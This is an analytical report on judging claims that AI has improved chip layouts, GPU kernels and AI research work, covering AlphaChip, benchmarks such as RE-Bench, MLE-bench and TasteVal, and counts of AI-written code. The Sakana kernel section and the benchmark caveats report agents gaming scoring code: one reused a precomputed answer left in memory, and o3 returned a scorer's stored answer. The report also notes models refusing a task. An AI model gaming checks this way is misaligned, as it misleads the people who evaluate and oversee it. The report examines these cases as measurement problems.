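Goldie and colleagues objected to nearly every part of the San Diego experiment. Cheng, Kahng and their colleagues then repeated it with changes that addressed most of these objections. A journal accepted the new paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

The most important objection was that the 2023 study had left out pre-training. Goldie and colleagues compared this to testing AlphaGo before it had been trained on any games of Go. They said that on Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. Cheng and colleagues replied that Google's code had not included pre-training scripts, and that its documentation described results without pre-training as comparable or better. Goldie and colleagues said the code had always supported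 pre-training, since this only means running the program on several designs.

In August 2024 Google released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU sections, which let Cheng and colleagues test the effect of pre-training directly. Pre-training did not save much time on three versions of Ariane. On two larger designs, training without it failed completely, while the pre-trained network produced usable layouts. Goldie and colleagues were therefore right that leaving out pre-training could put AlphaChip at a serious disadvantage. But annealing still had a slightly lower proxy cost than AlphaChip (0.693 against 0.707) on the larger of the two Ariane-based designs where both methods could be compared, which had 532 macros.

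Goldie and colleagues also objected that the 2023 study used too little compute and stopped several training runs too early. It used 26 processes to generate practice layouts and eight GPUs to train the network, while Google had used 512 processes and 16 GPUs. In the new study, Cheng and colleagues used 256 processes, doubled the recommended amount of training and usually repeated failed runs at least twice. They kept eight GPUs, citing a later Google paper that recommended this set-up. On Google's own version of Ariane, they reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 Google had published, which is good evidence that they were running the program properly.

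Goldie and colleagues also objected that the 2023 test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, much older than the sub-7-nanometre processes Google used. In the new study, Cheng and colleagues added designs for 7-nanometre processes and found the same overall pattern. But some of these designs used an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process, and Google's version of Ariane lacked the information needed to route its wires fully. Cheng and colleagues therefore answered much of the objection but did not recreate Google's tests on TPUs.

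The evidence on starting positions now favours Google. Before AlphaChip runs, commercial software gives every gate a rough position, which helps to group the gates into clusters. The 2023 study found that these positions could shorten the wires by up to 10%, which suggested that some of AlphaChip's success came from the commercial software. Goldie and colleagues replied that the network is never given these positions. When they ran a test on a TPU section without the positions, the wires became slightly shorter. Cheng and colleagues repeated their own test on a 7-nanometre design with the newer code and could not reproduce the original effect, as their wires were about 5% shorter without the starting positions.

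### Annealing and the final layout

Cheng and colleagues also improved the annealing baseline. Their program runs 80 searches at once and regularly replaces the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. They compared it with the pre-trained AlphaChip on three processor designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing had the lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip had better timing in most cases. The timing results therefore don't fully support their general conclusion that annealing is superior.

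The results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor, in a 7-nanometre process depend heavily on the choice of measure. For these results, commercial software routed the wires and calculated the delays. "Total lateness" is the sum of the times by which signals miss their deadlines.

| Layout method | Proxy cost | Wire length | Total lateness | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.908 | 8.9 m | 1,449 ns | 58 hours |
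| Simulated annealing | 0.808 | 7.3 m | 425 ns | 10 hours |
| Human expert | 1.186 | 6.5 m | 357 ns | Under 12 hours |

The human layout had the worst proxy cost but the shortest wires and best timing of the three. A commercial program from Cadence did better still, with 6.1 metres of wire and a total lateness of 240 nanoseconds, in about 40 minutes. AlphaChip took 58 hours in this test but would take less time at Google. Cheng and colleagues estimated that their equipment was about 2.6 times slower than the recommended set-up, and they trained for twice as long as recommended. Adjusting for both gives about 11 hours.

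Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with final wire length but only 0.09 with total lateness. Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by pointing out that language models also learn from a rough signal, predicting the next word. They also objected that Cheng and colleagues included only layouts with a low proxy cost. That choice probably lowers the correlation, since similar layouts are harder to rank, and the new study also excluded layouts with a high proxy cost, though its limit was slightly higher. Even so, someone choosing between good layouts needs to check the final result, because proxy cost barely predicts which one is fastest.

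### Unreleased data and use in TPUs

Google has released AlphaChip's code, though people can run some parts but not read them. Google keeps its TPU designs confidential. Goldie and colleagues say that a second Google team reproduced the *Nature* results, but that team had access to data that outsiders lack. They also complained that Cheng and colleagues had ignored more than ten requests for files from the 2023 study. The San Diego group has since published the code, scripts and data for its new study, and other researchers have reproduced its annealing results.

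Communications of the ACM reported that it asked Google and DeepMind for AlphaChip benchmark results and did not receive them. Patrick Madden, who studies chip layout at Binghamton University, told the magazine that companies can protect their secrets and still compare methods: "Everybody has a secret sauce—everybody—so we have open public benchmarks."

Google's best unpublished evidence comes from a test in May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU sections without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip ranked above one leading commercial program on 13 sections, below it on four and level with it on three. Against another, it ranked higher on 15, lower on one and level on four. It also came first more often than the human designers. Goldie and colleagues say that software licences prevent them from publishing a full comparison.

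Google then used 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, as well as seven in its Axion processors. Markov suggested that Google might have accepted inferior layouts to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd, because the TPU is a multibillion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the system. Repeated use suggests the layouts were good enough for an important product, but it does not show how much worse the chips would have been with layouts from annealing or newer commercial software.

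Both sides' results could be correct, because AlphaChip, like VeLO, may work best on problems similar to those it was trained on. Google trained AlphaChip on TPU sections and tested it on other TPU sections, while Cheng and colleagues tested it on different kinds of processors. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* claims by outsiders. In April 2026, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* still treated expert-level layout as an open research problem. It criticised AlphaChip for needing too many examples and proposed learning from experts' finished layouts instead.

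### OpenAI's work with AMD

General-purpose models are now also used in chip design. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. It also used them to improve processor cores based on the open standard RISC-V. Ferreira (2026) reported on OpenAI's work with the GPU maker AMD in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*. PPA stands for power, performance and area.

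A combined 14% gain in PPA is hard to interpret without separate figures for performance, power and area. If PPA means performance divided by the product of power and area, the design might be 14% faster with the other two unchanged, or each of the three might have improved by about 4.5%. The baseline matters too, because an early draft is easier to improve than a design that engineers have spent months refining.

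Ferreira also reported that a year's worth of chip development had "allegedly" taken under five months. That would be at least 2.4 times as fast, but the figure depends on an estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI. The GPU is not yet on sale, so outsiders cannot measure its speed or power use.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

AI can also get more computation out of existing chips by improving their kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Running a language model means running many kernels in sequence. Writing fast kernels takes specialist skill, but testing them looks easy, since a computer can check the answer and measure how long the kernel takes.

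In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. It used language models to write GPU programs called kernels, then tested them and built on the best ones. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common operations in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI.

Sakana had also released thousands of the kernels, and other programmers reran some of them within about a day. One kernel with a reported speed-up of about 150 times was actually about three times slower than the original. The scoring code calculated the correct answer with PyTorch before running the new kernel, and the kernel sometimes received the same area of memory, which still contained that answer. The kernel could then skip most of the work and pass the test, because the scoring code treated the old answer as the kernel's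 output.

Sakana acknowledged the flaw, apologised, and said it would correct the scoring code and revise its results. Its researchers later published a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. A search that keeps whatever scores best will also keep programs that exploit mistakes in the scoring, even if the language model did not intend to cheat. This error was found in a day because anyone with a suitable GPU could run the kernels, whereas the AlphaChip dispute has lasted for years.

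### From a faster kernel to faster training

Even a correctly measured kernel speedup may save little time overall. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its code-evolution system, had sped up an important kernel used to train its Gemini models by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The gap between the two figures follows from Amdahl's law:

overall saving = share of total time × (1 − 1/speed-up)

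A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7% less time. For this to cut Gemini's training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of that time (0.01 ÷ 0.187). If AlphaEvolve had made the kernel 100 times as fast, training would have taken only about 5% less time.

Saving 1% is valuable to Google because training a leading model uses so much compute. Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve also saved labour by reducing the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. The 23% measures neither of these gains. The test was sensible because the system searched for rules for dividing up large calculations using half of a set of realistic problem sizes, and the researchers tested the rules on the other half. But outsiders cannot rerun Gemini's training to check the 1%.

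AMD's *GEAK V3* describes agents that optimise kernels for AMD GPUs, and some of its results cover a complete workload. In an entry for MLPerf, an industry benchmark, a better attention kernel improved the performance of the open model GPT-OSS 120B by 8% to 10%. A new kernel for DeepSeek V4 raised overall output to 2.10 times the previous level. If nothing else changed, the old kernel must have taken at least 52% of the time (1 − 1/2.10). Such a large gain may partly reflect a slow starting point, and it applies to one set-up, with long inputs and 32 requests at once. AMD has released the agents' code, so others can test it on different workloads.

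### What a claim should come with

A company that says AI has improved a chip or a GPU kernel should publish the code and data, the result of an independent rerun, a measurement of the finished product, and a statement of where the tool is used.

Releasing code and data lets others find mistakes like Sakana's. An independent rerun should include a well-tuned baseline, because repeating the original comparison would repeat any weakness in it. It should also measure the final result. For a chip, that means testing the manufactured chip, or at least a fully routed layout. For a kernel, it means timing how long the whole model takes to train or run.

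Google reports 25 AlphaChip layouts in Trillium, but it should also report how many sections the chip has and how much people changed the layouts afterwards. Without those facts, readers can't calculate what share of the floorplanning AlphaChip did.

AMD could not publish the plans for an unreleased GPU without helping its competitors, but it could let an outside evaluator repeat the comparison on AMD's computers. OpenAI could also publish the same method's results on open RISC-V processors. Neither step would prove the exact 14% figure to the public, but both would make it easier to judge whether the method works.

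## Testing AI agents on machine learning engineering and research

Outsiders can give any public AI model a standard set of research tasks and compare its score with those of other models and people, whereas they can't repeat Google's tests on confidential chip designs. In the main benchmarks for AI R&D, agents enter data science competitions, speed up training code, replicate papers from scratch or choose which experiments to run. A score shows what a system can do under test conditions. How much it reveals about the share of AI R&D that is already automated depends on what the agent is given at the start, how its work is scored and which parts of the job the test leaves out.

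### MLE-bench

Kaggle is a website where organisations post data and a prediction problem, and people compete to build the most accurate model. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into a test for agents. Engineers picked them from 586 candidates, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025). The agent receives the original description and the data, and has 24 hours to prepare the data, train a model and submit a file of predictions. A program scores the file on examples the agent has not seen and checks where that score would have placed on the human leaderboard. The main result is the percentage of competitions in which the agent would have earned a medal. In the largest competitions, a bronze medal requires finishing in the top 10%.

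The best system at launch was OpenAI's o1-preview in an agent program called AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. By January 2026 an agent called ML-Master 2.0 had reached 56.4%, and much stronger models have come out since. The comparison with people is loose. The human competitors had weeks or months while the agents had 24 hours, but many of the humans competed years ago with older tools.

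The competitions fall into three tiers of difficulty, which *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) gives as under two hours of human work, two to ten hours, and more than ten. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can do much better or worse in a different scaffold, so a medal rate measures the model and its scaffold together. *FML-bench* (2025) argues that MLE-bench emphasises managing data and formatting submissions, perhaps at the expense of understanding machine learning.

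### RE-Bench and the time budget

METR's *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compares AI agents with experts working under a time limit. Its seven research engineering tasks include making a training script faster, writing a GPU kernel, and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. The agent starts with a working but weak solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution scores 1. Scores are based on a model's loss or a program's running time (*Measuring Data Science Automation*, 2025).

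The researchers recruited 61 experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. In 82% of the attempts they scored above zero, and in 24% they matched or beat the reference. The comparison with the best agents of 2024 depended on how much time both sides had:

| Total time per task | Higher score | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | AI agents | 4 times the experts' score |
| 8 hours | Experts | Narrow |
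| 32 hours | Experts | 2 times the agents' score |

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they found some improvement while the experts were still reading the code. The experts gained more from each additional hour. For the 32-hour result, researchers took the best of several eight-hour attempts by different experts, so no expert worked for 32 hours. They also took the best of several shorter attempts by the agents.

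In these results, AI either beat experts at research engineering or lost to them, depending on the time budget. Any such figure therefore needs its time budget next to it. The longest budget is the most relevant to research projects that last weeks. METR has since added RE-Bench to the larger set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons.

### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference. Agents must write the code from scratch and run the experiments, whereas CORE-Bench supplies the code. The researchers worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 items that can be graded separately. A language model marks each item as a pass or a fail, and the score is the weighted share of passes. An agent can therefore earn partial credit for correct code even if its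 experiments never run.

The best agent at launch, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On a subset of three papers, machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 reached 26.6%. The time budget mattered here too, since o1 was ahead for roughly the first day.

The full test is expensive, so many researchers use a lighter version called PaperBench Code-Dev, which *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes as grading the code without running it. Scores are much higher on this version than on the full test. In December 2025 an agent called DeepCode scored 75.9% on three papers, compared with 72.4% for the best human attempts. A claim that AI has passed human experts on "PaperBench" may refer only to the lighter version, which doesn't check whether the experiments give the right results. A newer benchmark, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), extends replication to papers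 from other disciplines.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure uses human working time as a scale of difficulty. Its tasks range from questions that take a person a few seconds to programming jobs that take many hours, such as speeding up a Python tool for testing trading strategies on past data, an example from the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

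1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it relies on estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

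Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the predicted chance of success is 80% on a 2-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour task and 20% on a 32-hour task. This agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, so anyone reporting a horizon has to state which one they mean.

An agent with a time horizon of 8 hours usually finishes tasks that take a person 8 hours much sooner than the person would, so the horizon does not mean that it can work alone for 8 hours. Its chance of success averages about half across such tasks but varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks close to that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

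The horizon has grown so fast that METR has struggled to find tasks long enough to measure it. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released ten weeks later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test, few or no tasks are near the length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, so small changes in the data can shift the estimate a lot. In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

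A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose title includes the phrase "getting harder to measure", added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

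The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the difference in speed between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

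### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

RE-Bench scores combine how well an agent chooses experiments with how quickly it codes them, so an agent that picks mediocre experiments can still do well by coding them quickly. The difference matters because choosing experiments well saves compute, while coding faster doesn't. Researchers call skill at choosing experiments "taste", and *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides it into choosing which problem to work on and choosing how to approach it.

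*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates the choice of approach by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between Researchers can't come from coding skill.

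There are eight open-ended tasks, and their details are secret. Jaffe and Sherburn published an unused task as an example. In it, the Researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on them predicts good text as well as possible. A first experiment might give each language an equal share with no filtering, as a baseline for later selections.

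Each attempt has up to 40 hours on one GPU and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to study the relevant literature first. The experts used the same Coder but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

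The main result is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed for a given score ÷ compute the model needed for the same score

If the expert's best score took 40 GPU-hours and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison favours the experts by using the best of about three human attempts per task but the average of six attempts by the model. But the experts could not consult an AI model, which a researcher in 2026 would normally do.

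A multiplier of 2.30 also doesn't mean that the model's final results were 2.3 times as good. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months. The multiplier can grow faster than the scores when progress on a task slows down, because a method that scores only slightly higher may then save many hours of compute.

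Jaffe and Sherburn also compared how the models and the experts worked. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could mistake luck for progress. A language model sorted 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality and classed none as containing a newly invented component. None of the experts' solutions met that standard either. Most combined known methods, which may be the sensible choice with only 40 GPU-hours.

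TasteVal gives the Researcher its problem, so it doesn't test whether AI can choose one. Other benchmarks try to test this by comparing models' judgements with people's. In TASTE, a test by Anthropic, the model chooses the better of two proposals for safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers, according to Anthropic. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models write proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests would penalise a good idea that people had overlooked.

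In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The task is difficult and METR's staff have high standards, but this is also ordinary work for a research organisation.

### Systems that write whole papers

Some systems carry out a whole research project. The best known is the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in August 2024. For about $15, it proposes an idea, edits a program that people have supplied, runs experiments, writes a paper and reviews it.

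*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) independently tested the system. Coding errors stopped 5 of its 12 experiments. Its simple literature search led it to label well-known techniques as new, and some of its papers contained placeholder text or invented numbers. Even so, a complete manuscript took only about three and a half hours of human work.

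The second version of Sakana's system wrote three papers for a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI. One paper received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. People chose the three papers from a larger set, and workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than main conferences do. Reviewers don't normally rerun experiments, so their scores mostly reflect how convincing a paper is. Both tests used models that are long out of date, and the first is weak evidence of what such systems can do today.

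### Why a score is not an automation share

Kaggle competitions are not a representative sample of machine learning engineering, so a medal in 56% of them does not mean that AI does 56% of the work. Like most benchmark tasks, they are clean and easy to score, and agents do best on such tasks. Developers can also train models directly on similar tasks, because these provide the clear scores that reinforcement learning needs.

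Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much a clear score helps. They made "messy" versions of four tasks in which the Researcher wasn't shown its score or told how the scoring worked. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, though both multipliers fell by about half. The experts had also worked with the score visible, so the comparison with them is biased against the models. METR likewise found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

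Benchmark tasks are also small and self-contained. TasteVal's run on a single GPU, and METR's come with everything a newcomer needs. Work inside a company depends on a large codebase, earlier conversations and things that colleagues know but haven't written down. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons projected from METR's data with figures from real use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam estimated the horizons from models' general capability scores, and some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from Epoch's own work. Newer benchmarks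 are designed to close this gap. *ARE-bench* (2026), for example, uses researchers' real sessions and workspaces.

Leaked answers can raise a model's score without any gain in ability. Kaggle competitors often publish their solutions, and a model's training data may include them. TasteVal avoids this by keeping its tasks secret, but this means outsiders can't check them or rerun the test.

Agents can also exploit the scoring program, as Sakana's kernel search did. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast kernel but instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. METR now uses both software and human reviewers to check for such cases. TasteVal's task instructions and software were designed to discourage cheating,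 and an auditing agent found none in the newest models' final submissions.

Repeated attempts raise scores too. On MLE-bench, o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt, but in 34.1% if any of eight attempts counted. If its chance of a medal had been the same in every competition, eight attempts would have produced one in 77% of them (1 − 0.831⁸). The much smaller rise means that it kept succeeding at the same competitions and failing at others. In real research, someone also has to recognise the best of the eight attempts, which is hard without a reliable score.

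### When a score understates ability

Evaluators rarely get the most out of a model. An attempt on TasteVal cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including pay. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, though the improvement was within the margin of error. A company that spent as much on the agent as on an expert might get considerably more from it than the evaluators did.

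A model may also refuse a task it could do. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left it out of their averages. Counting the refusals as failures would have made the averages reflect willingness as well as ability.

Time horizons can be too low because METR bases the human time for a task only on successful attempts. A task that most people failed can look short if one person finished it quickly. When ErnestScribbler took the failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

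Saturation hides ability as well. A flat trend on an old benchmark may mean only that the test has run out of difficult tasks.

### Matching benchmarks to tasks

Benchmark results are most useful alongside a list of AI R&D tasks, such as Epoch AI's. For each benchmark, the evaluator records what the agent receives and what the score depends on. The benchmark doesn't test work already done for the agent, such as choosing the research question or writing the scoring rule. It covers a task only if the agent has to do that task and doing it badly lowers the score.

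| Task | Benchmarks that cover it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a research question | TASTE, IdeaTaste | Whether the project would succeed |
| Designing experiments | TasteVal | Problems without a quick, reliable score |
| Preparing data and writing code | MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PaperBench | Large company codebases |
| Running experiments | MLE-bench, RE-Bench, PaperBench | Training across thousands of chips |
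| Interpreting results | TasteVal | Large or ambiguous experiments |
| Deciding whether to scale up | None of these | The whole task |
| Writing up findings | Reviews of the AI Scientist's papers | Whether the findings are true |

Averaging all the scores into one percentage would hide the most important gap, because three benchmarks in one row do not make up for an empty row. The table also shows which conclusions a new result can change. For example, another record on MLE-bench would add evidence about data and code but none about choosing a question.

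For the project on near-copies of mathematics problems, these benchmarks give good evidence that an agent could write the filter, train the two small models and suggest sensible follow-up experiments. They give much weaker evidence that it would have chosen to study near-copies over other ideas that needed the same compute. None of them tests an agent's ability to judge, from two small models, whether the change was worth building into the company's next main model.

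## Counting AI-written code and agent work inside companies

Benchmarks measure what agents can do on prepared tasks. To measure what agents do in everyday research, companies can count things their computers already record, such as lines of code, hours of agent activity and experiments. They most often publish the share of code that AI writes.

### The 90% forecast

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that after twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly".

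In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged into its codebase, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Counting every useful script, including those people run once and throw away, would bring the company's share closer to 90%. The estimates were rough because Redwood had no access to the company's records.

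Redwood Research expected Amodei's forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after he made it. Anthropic's figure for month 14 is that AI wrote more than 80% of merged lines of code, and excluding lines generated by other software could bring that share close to 90%. On that generous reading, Amodei was roughly right about the level but at least eight months too early.

### What "written by AI" can mean

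Code passes through several stages, and a company can count it at any of them. A programmer accepts a suggestion from an AI tool or lets an agent edit a file, then saves a group of related changes as a commit. A pull request bundles commits together and asks colleagues to review them. If they approve, the programmer merges the changes into the shared codebase, where somebody may later rewrite or delete them. An invented example shows how the share can change along the way:

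| Lines counted | From AI | From a person | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or typed | 3,000 | 300 | 91% |
| Committed | 1,500 | 250 | 86% |
| Merged | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Still in use six months later | 450 | 150 | 75% |

The share falls here because people discard more of the code that cost them little to produce.

Some figures measure AI's role in writing code without counting lines. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 developers, which found that AI helped write around a third of new software functions in the United States by the end of 2024. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with a survey by the software company Sonar, in which respondents estimated that AI "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. Both the Utrecht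 and Sonar figures include code that a person wrote with some help from AI.

Low-value code can inflate AI's share of code at any stage. Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 useful lines by hand, then asks an agent for 4,000 lines of charts and small tools they would never have bothered to write. AI's share is now 80%, although the agent has taken over none of the researcher's original work. If each extra line is worth a twentieth of an original one, the researcher's output has risen by only 20%.

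For this reason, Redwood guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive. One reader expected at least a fourfold gain, arguing that good companies hold developers responsible for the quality of what they merge. But well-written code can still do something unimportant.

### Anthropic's eightfold increase and Alphabet's 75%

Anthropic also reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before, but it gives two base periods. The opening of *When AI builds itself* compares today's output with 2021–2025, while the more detailed passage compares the typical engineer's daily output in the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The 2024 comparison is clearer because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. Including 2025 would raise the average, so eight times that average would be a bigger increase.

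Press accounts add to the confusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* uses the 2024 base. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* uses Anthropic leadership's broader estimate instead of the measured share of merged lines.

The eightfold increase helps explain the 80% share. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand, and now merges 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 come from people or other software, which is more than the engineer's total in 2024. Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% for the remaining code to fall below 100 lines. Much of Claude's code therefore seems to have added to the earlier output rather than replaced it, though gaps in Anthropic's records could hide some of what Claude wrote. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates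 the productivity gain.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported that AI's share of "new code" rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026). The description of what is counted has changed. Computer Weekly quoted Alphabet's finance chief as saying that "coding agents" wrote about half the code and engineers then reviewed it. The 75% covers code that AI generated and engineers approved (Kanchwala, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, 2026). Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so the 25% must come mostly from older tools such as autocomplete, and the three figures may not be comparable. They also cover all of Google's software, of which AI research is only a part.

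Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported in October that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought the percentage of code written by AI was no longer relevant, and that the company now tracks productivity and quality.

### A company that set out to double its output

When a company sets a target for a count, staff may find ways to raise the count without doing more useful work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that faced this risk. In June 2025 its technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

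Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of this might have happened without AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over the same months. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and kept growing with use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, with wide margins of error. He et al. think those methods understate a gain that grows over time, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

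By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. If AI had taken over 90% of the work and people had worked as much as before on the remaining 10%, output would have risen tenfold. The actual increase of 1.5 to 2.1 times is much closer to Redwood's guess than to its reader's.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. However, AI may also use more lines than a person to do the same thing. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

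The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals only reflect faults that somebody notices, and people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, but when Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of them.

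This company was a favourable place to use AI because it didn't limit spending and had many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and was not statistically significant.

### From lines of code to releases

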